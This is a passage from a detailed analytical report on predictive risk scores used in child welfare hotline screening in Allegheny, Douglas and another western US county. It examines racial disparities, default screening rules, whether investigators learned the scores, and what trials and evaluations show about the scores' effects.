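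The county presents the overrides as a sign that staff use a good tool sensibly. Cheng and colleagues, looking at much the same behaviour, conclude that the overrides kept the tool from widening racial gaps. They advise caution even about defaults that staff can override, since these may discourage useful disagreement.

### What happened to racial gaps

To test what the staff contributed, Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions under the first version of the tool, between August 2016 and May 2018, with a hypothetical policy based on the score alone. Under that policy, every child with a score of 15 or more would be investigated and the other cases would be closed.

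Their published numbers need replacing. In April 2022 the county told them that their data identified some children wrongly and recommended a different way of excluding families with active cases, then sent a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, reran the analysis. The new results, as shares of children screened in, were:

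| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool deciding alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The staff's decisions produced a much smaller gap than the tool alone would have. But the county never let the tool decide alone, and Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison "purely theoretical". The gap hardly changed from the hotline's earlier record.

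The comparison is still useful evidence about how much screeners rely on the tool. If they had followed its every recommendation, the gap between Black and white children would have more than doubled. But that policy would also have investigated more families, covering about 59 percent of Black and white children combined instead of the actual 47 percent. In the original analysis, the screeners' gap was smaller than the tool's at every cut-off from 10 to 20, so the choice of 15 doesn't explain the result.

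Cheng and colleagues had also reported that the tool alone would have matched later removals and repeat referrals 4.5 percentage points more often than the staff did. On the corrected data, it would have done so 2 points less often, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the analysis shows whether the tool or the staff is more accurate.

Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped build the tool, find a larger improvement over a longer period. Their data run from 2010 to September 2019 and cover the tool's first two versions and the first months of the third. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral involving a Black child than one involving only white children, and this gap shrank by 3.3 points after the launch. Stapleton and colleagues, whose data began in 2015 and who counted children rather than referrals, found a smaller gap before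 the launch. The county's review cites an earlier version of Rittenhouse and colleagues' work as evidence that the tool "is reducing, not increasing, racial disparities", but does not mention Cheng and colleagues' results in that discussion.

The model gives Black families higher scores, but it could still narrow the gap between Black and white families because staff had been treating families with the same score differently. Among referrals scoring 18 to 20, they had been about 9 percentage points more likely to screen in Black families. The default pushed both groups towards investigation, but it pushed white families further, and the gap in this band fell by 6 percentage points. Across all scores, the improvement was sharp in the first year and then partly faded, but it lasted among the highest scores.

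### The pull of the default

The lasting change in the top band suggests that the default affects screeners' decisions more than the score does. Rittenhouse and colleagues reach a similar view and warn that a tool that informs staff without proposing a decision may have different effects. Their comparison can't fully separate the effect of the score from that of the default, because families in the top band get both a high score and a default.

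Comparing families on either side of the threshold comes closer. Families that score just below the cut-off for the default are very similar to those that score just above it, but only the second group has investigation as its preset outcome. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) used this comparison to study how investigations affect children. In the two months after the referral, children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive care than those just below, and their parents were more likely to go to jail. The families' histories differ too little to explain these results. The most likely explanation is that the default led supervisors to investigate families they would otherwise have left alone.

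In the middle of the scale, which includes the Novaks' 16, there is no default and much less sign that the score influences decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that investigations rose mainly among families with the highest scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that they fell among those with moderate scores. A supervisor could still send an investigator to the Novaks because of the 16, but for most such families the decision probably depends on the allegation and the records. The county's 2024 review extends the comparison to December 2020, under the third version, and again finds fewer investigations at the bottom of the scale and more at the top. By then the low-risk default reached up to 12, so for families with older children the software was proposing a decision over most of the scale.

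## What Allegheny's investigators decided without seeing the score

Allegheny County and two groups of researchers have published figures on which families investigators accepted for service, and all of them assume the investigators were blind to the score. If so, the investigator's decision can serve as a second opinion on the hotline's choice of families. But figures that depend on this assumption can't show that the firewall works when read the same way, so they need a different interpretation here.

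### Acceptance rates by score band

In its April 2019 FAQ, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported how often investigators accepted families in each score band under the first version of the tool. The figures cover GPS referrals from December 2016 to November 2018. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it, which is the share of all referrals in each band that ended with an open case.

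| Score band | Investigated | Accepted, of those investigated | Accepted, of all referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mandatory" | 61% | 45% | 27% |
| High | 47% | 41% | 19% |
| Medium | 42% | 37% | 16% |
| Low | 31% | 35% | 11% |
| No score | 23% | 29% | 7% |
| All | 41.4% | 39.1% | 16.2% |
| A year before the tool | 45.5% | 34.3% | 15.6% |

The Novaks' score of 16 would have put them in the high band. Of every 100 families in that band, the hotline sent investigators to 47, and the investigators accepted 19.

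A referral in the "mandatory" band was about two and a half times as likely as a low-scoring one to end with a case. Most of that difference arose at the hotline, where staff were twice as likely to send it for investigation. Once an investigator had the referral, it was only 1.3 times as likely as a low-scoring one to lead to a case.

Still, investigators accepted high-scoring families more often. The hotline handled about 1,000 GPS referrals a month, so the figures cover roughly 10,000 investigations, too many for chance to explain the difference. Acceptance rates would rise with the score if investigators had been learning the scores and letting them influence their decisions. But the rates would also rise if the firewall worked perfectly, because investigators read the same histories that the model uses.

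The pattern also predates the tool. In a June 2023 draft of their study, Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated the scores that earlier referrals would have received. Among white families investigated between January 2013 and the tool's launch, investigators generally opened cases more often when this retrospective score was higher. Nobody had calculated the scores at the time, so the investigators could not have known them. A pattern like this is unsurprising, because the developers had trained the model on what followed earlier investigations.

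The rates in the table probably also understate how closely a family's need matches its score. The hotline investigates a low-scoring family mainly when the call itself is alarming. If the Novaks had scored 4, the nurse's report of hunger might not have led to an investigation, but a report of a toddler alone in the street would have. Investigators therefore see the most worrying low-scoring families and a wider range of high-scoring ones, which narrows the gap in acceptance rates, while leaked scores would widen it. Because both could happen at once, the ten-point gap between the top and bottom bands doesn't by itself show whether the scores influenced investigators.

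### Fewer investigations, slightly more cases

The last two rows of the table compare the tool's first two years with the year from December 2014 to November 2015. Before the tool, every 1,000 referrals led to 455 investigations, and the agency opened 156 cases. Afterwards, the same number of referrals led to fewer investigations (414) but slightly more cases (162).

The obvious explanation is that the hotline got better at choosing which families to investigate. If it had dropped those 41 investigations at random, investigators accepting cases at their old rate of 34.3 percent would have accepted 142 of the remaining 414. They accepted 162. On this account, investigators judged families as they always had, and the hotline sent them 20 more families who met their standard than random selection would have.

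The totals would be the same if the investigators' judgement had changed instead. Suppose the hotline chose no better than before, so only 142 of the 414 families met the old standard. If investigators also opened cases on 20 of the other 272, or about 7 percent, the county would still report 162 cases and an acceptance rate of 39.1 percent. The totals can't show which account is right, and the truth could be a mixture.

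Calls were rising too. The Stanford evaluation described below compares two periods, and the number of children referred grew from about 1,600 a month in the first to about 1,900 in the second. A hotline with more calls and no more investigators has to close a larger share of referrals. If it closes the weakest ones, the acceptance rate goes up whether or not anyone has a score.

A rough calculation suggests that the score's most direct effect, shifting investigations towards high-scoring families, explains little of the rise in the acceptance rate. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures, the screen-in rate for top-scoring referrals rose from 58 to 71 percent while the overall rate stayed near 45 percent. If top-scoring referrals were a quarter of the total, their share of investigations rose from about 32 to 39 percent, or seven more in every hundred. Investigators accepted top-scoring families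 10 percentage points more often than low-scoring ones, so this shift would raise the acceptance rate by less than one percentage point, whereas it actually rose by almost five.

Most of the rise must therefore have come from within the bands. Hotline staff may have become better at choosing among families with similar scores, perhaps by paying more attention to the allegation. The calls may have changed, or investigators may have begun to judge similar families differently.

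### What the assignment itself reveals

An investigator who can't see the score still knows that the hotline decided to send her, and that decision carries some information about the score. Suppose she knows only that a family's referral was either "mandatory" or low-scoring, with equal chances of each. The hotline investigates 61 of every 100 "mandatory" referrals and 31 of every 100 low-scoring ones. Once she learns that it has sent her to this family, the probability that the referral was "mandatory" rises from 50 to 66 percent (61 out of 92). Restricting her access to the score can't prevent this inference, because she can make it from the assignment alone.

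Much of this signal would exist without the tool, because about half of the hotline's preference for top-scoring referrals predates the launch. The tool can account for at most about the other half.

The signal also can't help an investigator tell her GPS families apart, because the hotline has chosen all of them. So it can't explain why she accepts more of the high-scoring ones. But if she hears that the hotline now uses a model and believes that it picks families better than before, she might expect to find something on every GPS visit. She would then open more cases in every score band without learning any scores. Her CPS visits would give her no such hint, because the hotline doesn't choose them.

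### The Stanford evaluation

The county hired two Stanford University researchers to measure the tool's effects. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared 31,190 children named in GPS referrals from January 2015 to July 2016 with 33,966 named between December 2016 and May 2018. They left out the tool's first four months, when it gave a score only if the county already had a record of a child named in the call. Many babies therefore had no score, even when the county knew a lot about their parents.

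The main measure of the hotline's accuracy depends partly on investigators' decisions. It is the share of investigated children for whom the agency took further action or, if it took none, about whom somebody called again within 60 days. Further action means opening a case, reopening an old one or adding the referral to a case that is already open. A second call counts as a sign that the child was worth investigating, even though the investigator found nothing to act on. This is a sensible way to judge a hotline, but it is less useful for judging investigators, who don't decide whether somebody calls again. Because the main results combine further action with repeat calls, part of any rise may have nothing to do with investigators' decisions.

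The share rose from 42.9 to 46.6 percent. After adjusting for differences between the two groups of children, including the household's risk band, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimated the rise at 2.9 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 1 to 5. Adjusting for risk band largely removes the effect of investigating more high-scoring families, yet about three quarters of the rise remains. This fits the rough calculation above, in which most of the change happened among families with similar scores.

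They also followed the share month by month. When the tool came into full use, the share was about 10 points above its earlier trend, and it then fell by almost half a point a month. The launch may not explain that jump, because the share had moved just as far without any tool. It fell from about 54 percent in August 2013 by about 11 points over the next 17 months.

The county changed other hotline practices at the same time. It had required a preliminary home visit, or field screen, for any household with a child under seven, and it began requiring one only for households with a child under four. Screeners, who had mainly gathered information for their supervisors, also began making their own recommendations. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince therefore usually write of the effects of the tool "and associated policies". They add that an abrupt change they did not measure could account for part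 of the result.

The clearest pattern was by race. In the adjusted figures, the share rose by 6.5 points among white children and stayed the same among Black children. In the unadjusted figures, the share had been 8 points higher for Black children than for white children, and the gap shrank to about 1 point. By the evaluation's estimate, the hotline correctly screened in about 24 more children a month than before, almost all of them white. The evaluation did not cover removals.

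### Case openings and removals in a longer record

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied a longer period and counted referrals instead of children. Their June 2023 draft covers case openings and removals up to 2020. The published article of July 2026 stops at September 2019 and reports removals but not case openings.

Both versions measure whether outcomes changed more for Black families than for white families once the tool was in use. Other efforts to treat families more equally could also produce such a difference. As a check, Rittenhouse and colleagues made the same comparison among CPS referrals, because the score can't change which of those reach an investigator. If the racial gap narrowed among GPS referrals but not CPS referrals, the tool is more likely to be the cause.

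In the 2023 draft's data, investigators opened cases on 38.8 percent of the 40,405 GPS referrals they investigated. Before the tool was introduced, they were about 6 percentage points more likely to open a case when the referral involved a Black child. Afterward, the gap nearly closed, narrowing by 5.2 points, or by 5.6 when the comparison includes CPS referrals. Most of the change came from white families, whose rate of case openings rose by 3.5 points relative to CPS referrals. The change among Black families was too small to separate from chance.

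The pattern for removals was different. According to the published article, referrals involving a Black child had been 3.7 percentage points more likely to lead to a removal within three months, and that gap narrowed by 1.9 points. The comparison with CPS referrals puts the narrowing at 1.7 points, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true effect could be close to zero. Both estimates cover all GPS referrals, including those the hotline closed. Most of the narrowing happened among families scoring 18 to 20.

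In the draft, Rittenhouse and colleagues also look at removals among investigated families alone. The rate for Black families fell by 1.9 points relative to CPS referrals, while the rate for white families barely changed. The researchers offer two explanations. The tool may have brought Black families to the agency's attention earlier, when help at home could still take the place of removal. Or it may have led to investigations of Black families who had high scores but little chance of an early removal, and whom the hotline would not otherwise have sent for investigation.

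Under the first explanation, some children stay at home who would otherwise have gone into care. Under the second, the removal rate falls only because investigators visit more families who were never likely to lose a child, and some of those families may have gained nothing from the visit.

### How far the two studies disagree

The two studies agree more closely on the racial gap in case openings than their conclusions suggest. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's adjusted figures show a shift of 6.5 points, slightly more than the 5.2 to 5.6 in the 2023 draft, and both studies attribute most of it to white families. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince conclude that there were "no large or consistent differences" between groups of children, but that conclusion covers several outcomes and methods, and on some of these the groups did change by similar amounts. In the month-by-month series, for example, the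 jump at the launch was 10 points for white children and 8 for Black children.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince estimate an overall rise of 2.9 points, while the 2023 draft says that case openings rose by 8.8 points "overall". The two figures seem to disagree partly because the draft's counts only case openings and Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's includes repeat calls, but mainly because they describe different periods.

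The draft's statistical model gives each calendar year its own baseline. Only 2016 has referrals from both before and after the launch, so the 8.8-point figure in effect compares the last months of that year with the first. Its closest match in the Stanford evaluation is therefore the 10-point jump at the launch, not the 2.9-point average over the next year and a half. The 8.8 points is also, strictly, the figure for white families, and the same model gives about 3.7 points for Black families.

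Over a longer period the rise disappears. The draft's unadjusted figures imply that case openings among investigated GPS referrals rose by about 2 points for white families and fell by about 4 points for Black families between the 19 months before the launch and August 2016 to December 2020. In their later evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found acceptance rates well below their level before the tool. Yet hotline staff were still investigating more high-scoring families in 2020. If better selection had mainly caused the early rise, the rise should have lasted as long as the selection did, unless something else was pushing acceptance down.

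### Better selection or changed judgement

Investigators can change their standards for reasons that have nothing to do with a score. A new director, a child's death in the news or a shortage of foster homes could each make them more or less willing to open a case. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore go too far when they reason that, because investigators don't see the score, any change in their average decisions "must be driven by changes in the composition" of the investigated families. The county draws the same conclusion from the Stanford results.

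CPS referrals partly test whether investigators had become stricter in general. If they had, they should have opened more CPS cases as well, but the rate fell by about 1 point among both white and Black families. This is fairly good evidence against a general change of standards. It does not rule out a change limited to GPS visits, such as the raised expectations described above. Opening a CPS case is also a different kind of decision, since investigators do so after only about 12 percent of CPS referrals.

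The results for confirmed allegations are less clear. The published article counts an investigation as a false positive if no allegation was confirmed. Among GPS referrals, false positives fell from 21.7 to 17.8 percent of all referrals for white families, and from 24.8 to 20.2 percent for Black families. Over the same period, the share of CPS referrals with a confirmed allegation fell from 21 to 12 percent for white families and from 24 to 13 percent for Black families.

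Rittenhouse and colleagues find the contrast reassuring, because a general trend can't explain an improvement in one group when the other got worse. But the score wasn't used to choose CPS referrals, so a drop that large means the calls, the investigators' standards or the records changed for some other reason. The cause may be the records. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, Pennsylvania's rules require unfounded reports to be deleted after little more than a year but founded ones to be kept for at least five. Some unfounded CPS reports from 2015 and 2016 may therefore be missing, which would make investigators of that time look more willing to confirm abuse than they were. Whatever caused the drop, CPS referrals are not a steady enough comparison for the method.

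The distribution of the increase across scores is more informative about leaks. The 2023 draft reports that, once the tool was in use, case openings among investigated families were higher across the whole range of scores. That counts against a widespread leak, because investigators who knew the scores should have opened more cases on high-scoring families and perhaps fewer on low-scoring ones. The pattern is consistent with better selection within each score band, but equally consistent with investigators having come to expect more from every GPS referral.

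The results at the highest scores are harder to explain by selection alone. Among investigated families, removals rose across most of the score range but not at the top. Rittenhouse and colleagues suggest that the default had brought less serious referrals into the top group. If so, investigators who kept to the same standard should have opened cases on a smaller share of that group, but they opened cases on a larger share. In the published article, too, investigations without a confirmed allegation became less common among the highest-scoring referrals, even though the hotline was investigating more of them.

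There are harmless explanations for this. A family can need help for years without its children being in immediate danger, and the default may have brought in many such families. Investigators would then have good reason to open a case but none to seek a removal. The county may also have started offering services where it would once have gone to court. But investigators who had heard that a referral was "mandatory" would produce the same figures at the top of the scale, and neither study rules that out.

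### Whether anyone checked the firewall

The evidence that investigators did not know the score consists mostly of descriptions of how the system is set up. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services wrote in 2019 that investigative practice "does not vary in any way" with the score, and that it had been "successful in applying" the restriction on investigators' access. It gave no evidence for either statement beyond the restriction itself. Rittenhouse and colleagues rely on investigators' lack of access to the score and on the separate offices, which leave screeners and investigators "little chance to interact".

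None of these studies or county documents reports a check on whether investigators remained unaware of the scores, such as a review of access logs, a search of case notes for references to the score, or interviews with investigators about whether they had heard one. The county may have made such a check without publishing it.

Allegheny County hired a consulting firm, Hornby Zeller Associates, to study how staff responded to the tool. The firm surveyed call screeners in September 2016 and February 2017. It also interviewed administrators and staff before the launch and, four months after it, a wider group that included child welfare staff and people from the family court. The firm asked county staff how the tool affected their work, so it had a natural opportunity to ask investigators whether they ever learned a score. The county's summary of the results describes what screeners thought of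 the training, the display and the accuracy of the scores, but reports nothing about investigators.

An episode in late 2017 shows why a written rule is not enough. The hotline was understaffed and had more calls than it could handle, so workers began sorting referrals into piles by how serious they sounded before running the score. Some referrals in the "likely not serious" pile turned out a week or two later to have high scores. Front-line managers did not report the problem, and the county had no monitoring that would have caught it. The county wrote that "we were lucky to catch the issue at all", and has since begun to track how long each step takes. Nobody had shown an investigator a score, but hotline staff had departed from a basic procedure without the county's leaders knowing, and a screener who mentions a high score on the phone would be much harder to notice.

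Checking would not be difficult. The county already stores the scores, so an auditor could search investigators' notes for words such as "mandatory" or "high-risk protocol" and see whether they appear more often in the files of high-scoring families. Researchers could also ask investigators and people with no connection to the hotline to read the same files and guess each family's score band. If the investigators guessed better, they would probably be getting hints from outside the file.

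Researchers could use CPS referrals to test statistically whether scores leak to investigators. The tool also scores these referrals but doesn't affect which ones reach an investigator, so researchers could compare families just above and just below the high-risk threshold, as Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey did to study children's well-being. If investigators opened more cases on families just above the threshold, and had not done so before August 2016, a leak would be the most likely reason. Neither research team reports having run this comparison.

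## Screening with and without a score in Douglas County and another large county

Most of the evidence from Allegheny County compares the years before and after the tool was introduced, so the score's effect is hard to separate from other changes at the hotline. A better test lets some screening teams see the score while others work without it during the same months. Douglas County, Colorado, began such a test in 2019, and researchers transcribed some of the teams' discussions. In a larger western county, a limitation of the computer system determined which teams saw the score, and the results were much less clear. The score seems to have changed few decisions in either county, which limits how much it can influence investigators by changing which families they investigate.

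### A score that arrives after the decision

Douglas County is a wealthy, fast-growing suburb of Denver with about 346,000 residents in 2018. Most of its referrals go to a RED team (for "read, evaluate, direct"), in which at least one supervisor and two caseworkers discuss the report and agree on whether to investigate. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes how the county added a risk score to these meetings. Like Allegheny's, the score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts removal within two years. The model uses child welfare and public benefits records but no criminal records, so the month Adam Novak's mother spent in jail would not affect the family's score.

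Before the launch, the developers calculated scores for referrals from January 2016 to April 2017. Staff had screened in 46 percent of the children with a score of 1 and screened out more than 40 percent of those with a score of 20. If teams had followed the scores closely, many of these decisions would have been different.

Douglas County first tested two ways of showing the score. For about two weeks, teams saw it before they discussed a referral, and for about the next two weeks they saw it only after reaching a preliminary decision. Showing the score early could save time and might reduce confirmation bias, but staff worried that a high score would prevent discussion. The county chose to show it after the preliminary decision. In Allegheny County, the screener runs the score before making a recommendation. Douglas County's approach probably weakens the score's influence, because the team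 has already committed to an answer before seeing it.

Vaithianathan and colleagues report that whether investigators should see the score was "a point of considerable debate" here too. An investigator sent to a family because of a high score, without being told the score, might be puzzled if the allegation looked minor and might miss the chance to offer help. But knowing the score could interfere with her clinical judgement. The county decided to withhold it "at this stage".

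In Douglas County, people who had seen a family's score could later work on the investigation. This is less likely in Allegheny, where screeners and investigators work in separate offices. Douglas County's RED teams changed daily and were drawn from a pool of about 30 front-line staff and ten supervisors and managers. The county said only that it would "try to avoid" assigning an investigation to a caseworker who had sat on the team for that referral. It made no such commitment about supervisors, so a supervisor who had seen the Novaks' score of 16 might check the investigator's conclusions a month later.

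### The randomized trial

The trial began in February 2019 and was to last a year, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Each morning an administrator used an online randomizer to decide which RED teams would see scores, so about half of the referrals were handled with a score and half without. If nobody steered particular referrals to particular teams, the two halves should have contained similar families, and any difference in decisions too large to be chance would be an effect of the score.

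Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman evaluated the trial. The caseworkers' "investigation decisions" in their paper's title are RED teams' decisions about whether to investigate. The trial did not give investigators the scores.

Teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk referrals but no more likely to close low-risk ones (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*). The researchers suggest that caseworkers worried more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family needlessly. If so, a team might decide to investigate because of a score of 19 but not feel confident enough to close a referral because of a score of 2.

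Decisions also became a little faster. In its summary of a 2023 version of the evaluation, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that processing time per referral fell by about 5 percent. RED teams spent about 12 minutes on the average referral, so if the reduction applied to the meeting, it came to roughly half a minute. The department also reports that staff relied less on the score when they had better information from other sources.

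The trial may understate the score's effect. Staff rotated between teams, so caseworkers on a team without scores might remember what kinds of families tend to score high, which would make the two groups' decisions more alike. Teams also saw the score only after they had made a decision, and it might have had a larger effect if they had seen it before.

Neither summary reports whether the score changed what investigators later found, how often they opened cases or how many children they removed. The results therefore show only how the score affected which families screeners chose for investigation.

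### What the teams said about the score

Eiermann and colleagues also examined how the teams talked. The county filmed 52 RED team meetings, and the 41 usable recordings cover 207 referrals, some of which went to teams with the score and some to teams without it.

On average, teams spent about ten minutes on the family's history, the new report and their initial discussion. That left less than two minutes for everything else, including the score. If the score matched their decision, caseworkers noted it and moved on to the next referral. One caseworker said that a low score after a decision to close "sounds about right". The researchers never saw anyone question a score that matched the team's decision.

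Scores near the middle frustrated the teams, who had to decide whether to investigate and could not tell which choice a middling score supported. One caseworker said of a score of 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." Another called such scores "useless". The screen also showed how often children with each score were later removed from home, from less than 5 percent for scores below 9 to 35 percent for a score of 20. Teams could have used these percentages to choose a threshold, but they discussed only the score.

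When a score contradicted their judgment, caseworkers usually looked for a reason to discount it. One guessed that a family would score 8, learned that the score was 15, asked whether there was much history, and decided to "stick with 8". A team closed a referral with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the parents' past drug use. Another referral, for suspected neglect, also scored 19, and the team closed it after a caseworker pointed out that the child had food and soap and had eventually got home from school.

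Some of these reasons were sound. The model doesn't include what the caller has just alleged, so a team that has read the report knows something the score can't reflect. Other reasons rested on mistakes. Several caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model had no criminal records. Their scepticism was also a kind of confirmation bias, because they formed a view of the family first and looked for faults in the score only when it differed from that view.

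A high score changed the decision in only two referrals. One concerned possible physical abuse. The team had planned to close it because important information was missing, but after seeing a score of 16, a caseworker urged the others to reconsider some cuts that might have been scratches. The other concerned possible sexual abuse of a child who already had an open referral, so the team had planned to close the new report as a duplicate. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker was no longer comfortable with that, and the team messaged the colleagues handling the open referral about the new concerns and proposed a single investigation.

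That message is a good example of a trace. Eiermann and colleagues don't say that it mentioned the score. Even if it didn't, its recipients learned that the RED team was worried, and the team had contacted them because of a score of 20.

Two changes out of 207 referrals is about 1 percent. Only some of the teams had the score, so the rate among referrals with a score was higher, perhaps 2 percent if those referrals were about half of the total.

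Across all the referrals, the researchers found no clear relation between scores and decisions, which they take as further evidence that scores rarely changed minds. This evidence is weaker than it seems. In Allegheny County, screen-in rates rose with the score before anyone could see it, so the two can be related even when the score has no influence. The lack of a clear relation in Douglas County may mean only that RED teams considered different factors from those in the model. The estimate is also imprecise enough that a family's odds of investigation could be about 1.8 times those of a family scoring ten points lower and still fall within the margin of error.

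The recordings come from one county soon after the tool's launch, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were watching. The recordings may also miss some of the score's influence, because the county planned for its intake manager and an administrator to review any high-scoring referral that a RED team wanted to close, and they would have made any reversal after the meeting. One team worried aloud that a supervisor might overturn its decision "because of the score". The transcripts end at the screening decision, so they don't cover what investigators found.

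### A county where only morning teams could see the score

In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a county they describe only as large, semi-urban and in the western United States. The county's model has the same number of predictors (460) and training records (221,519) as Douglas County's, so the two tools are probably closely related. Vaithianathan led the development of the Douglas tool.

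Each screening team in this county has a supervisor and up to three caseworkers, and has an hour to discuss up to four referrals. From December 2021, the supervisor could open a dashboard that showed the score with a colour, from green for very low risk to red for very high. Because of a technical constraint, the case management system could display the score in morning sessions but not afternoon ones.

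Simply comparing morning and afternoon teams would be misleading, because they may handle different referrals or have different habits. A method called difference-in-differences deals with this by comparing how much each group *changed*. Suppose that morning teams screened in 50 percent of referrals before the tool and 46 percent afterwards, while afternoon teams went from 45 to 44 percent. The morning rate fell by 4 points, but the afternoon rate fell by 1 point without any score, so the method attributes the remaining 3 points to the score:

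(46 − 50) − (44 − 45) = −3

The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, an assumption known as parallel trends. The estimate measures the effect of making the score available, whether or not the supervisor looked at it.

In their abstract, Haim and Vaithianathan say they applied this design to about 130,000 records from October 2020 to September 2023, each pairing one child with one referral. They conclude that access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk referrals, did not affect higher-risk ones, and moved some families from formal investigations to a less intrusive track. They add that these effects were modest and faded with time.

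But the method needs the morning and afternoon rates from before the launch, which they didn't have. They list as a limitation that unreliable timestamps prevented them from separating morning and afternoon sessions over the whole period and made a difference-in-differences estimate "impossible to implement". Their main regressions use far fewer records, about 22,800 for the effect of having the score available and 6,845 for the effect of using it.

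Adding up the coefficients in the fullest version of each regression gives these changes in the share of referrals screened in, in percentage points:

| Predicted risk | Score available | Score used |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 | −1.8 |
| Low | −4.0 | −9.1 |
| Medium | −2.2 | −8.6 |
| High | +4.8 | −4.2 |
| Very high | +1.6 | −1.7 |

Both columns fit the conclusion that teams investigated fewer low-risk families, though some of the estimates are small enough to be due to chance. For high-risk families, the "available" column shows an increase and the "used" column shows a decrease. The increase is hard to reconcile with the claim that the score had no effect for these families. The "used" column is also harder to interpret because supervisors chose when to consult the score and may have done so mainly for referrals they found difficult.

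The raw figures after the launch again show a difference in the opposite direction. Morning teams, which could see the score, screened in 48 percent of referrals, while afternoon teams screened in 37 percent. Perhaps morning teams had already investigated more before the launch, but the figures that would settle this are missing.

Haim and Vaithianathan also compared referrals just below and just above each line between two colours, which doesn't depend on the time of day. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey did much the same at Allegheny's high-risk threshold. Referrals just above the line between orange and red led to more investigations, and more formal ones, than referrals just below it. The other lines made no difference, except that referrals just above the line between very low and low risk unexpectedly led to fewer investigations.

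The jump at red appeared even though this county, unlike Allegheny, had set no default and had not told staff what to do with a red score. But the strange result at the lowest line is a reason to be cautious about all four results. The same comparison among afternoon referrals, where nobody saw a colour, would be a useful check, but the researchers don't report one.

The choice of track could also affect findings. Only a formal investigation requires the caseworker to decide whether maltreatment occurred, and a confirmed allegation can put a parent on a state registry and bar them from certain jobs. If a red score moved the Novaks from the informal track to the formal one, it would have made such a finding possible without changing the investigator's judgement. In the fullest regressions, teams sent more high-risk referrals to formal investigation both where the score was available (about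 7 points more) and where they used it (about 6), although neither comparison isolates the score's effect. The team also sets a deadline of three or five days for the first visit, from which the investigator can guess how worried the team was.

Haim and Vaithianathan do not say whether investigators could see the score. Screening teams pass each referral to another unit, but the screeners are caseworkers who each screen several times a month. The researchers mention no rule to stop a caseworker from later working with a family whose score she saw while screening.

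Unlike the published summaries of the Douglas trial, this study reports outcomes after screening. Within 75 days, the agency had removed 0.36 percent of the children whose team consulted the score and 0.13 percent of the others. These were only about 16 and 10 children, too few to support much of a conclusion, especially since supervisors decided when to look at the score. After two years the figures were 2.1 and 1.7 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

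The results for repeat calls conflict. In one comparison, somebody reported the child again within 720 days in 56 percent of cases where the team had used the score and 51 percent where it hadn't. In another, larger comparison, repeat calls were 3 percentage points less common when the team used the score. Short follow-up may explain the second result. The tool launched in December 2021 and the referral data end in September 2023. If the repeat calls come from the same data, nobody could have followed a child for the full 720 days after a decision made with the score, which alone would make repeat calls look rarer.

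### How much can pass through the choice of families

Selection can affect investigators' findings only through the referrals on which the score changed the screening decision. Suppose a RED team would investigate 60 referrals without a score, and investigators would open cases on 18 of them, or 30 percent. Because of the score, the team investigates two more families. If investigators open cases on both, the rate becomes 20 out of 62, or 32 percent. If they open cases on neither, it becomes 18 out of 62, or 29 percent. In general, when a score adds *a* families to the *N* that a team would have investigated anyway, the rate can change by at most *a*/(*N* + *a*), which here is about 3 percentage points.

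A weak effect at screening would also make it easier to detect whether scores were leaking to investigators. If Douglas County's investigators had started opening cases 10 percentage points more often on referrals from teams with the score, two extra families in a hundred could not explain the increase. It would more likely mean that investigators were learning the scores, or something close to them. In Allegheny County, where the score influenced screeners' decisions more, the composition effect could be larger and could hide a larger leak.

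A score can leave traces even when it doesn't change the screening decision. If a RED team has already decided to visit the Novaks and then sees a 16, the decision stays the same and the trial records no effect. But the caseworkers may leave the meeting more worried and write a more urgent note. If the county assigns the case to one of them, which it tries to avoid, the investigator will know the score. The transcripts show people accepting scores without question because they agreed with the decision, and a study of screening decisions is least able to detect the influence of those scores.

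A small effect in two places does not mean a small effect everywhere. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial in Larimer County, also in Colorado, in which hundreds of social workers used a score in real time. Haim and Vaithianathan cite its finding that access to the score reduced hospital-reported injuries to children. A score can reduce injuries without much change in the number of investigations if it leads screeners to choose different children to investigate.

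An average can also hide a large effect on the few families with extreme scores. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 referrals get the top score of 20, and that teams would investigate 17 of them without seeing the score. If teams investigate six more because they see it, only 0.6 percent of all decisions change, which a trial could easily miss. But about a quarter of the top-scoring families investigated, six of 23, would be investigated because of the score. These families are also the most likely to have a child removed, so even a few extra investigations among them could affect removals.

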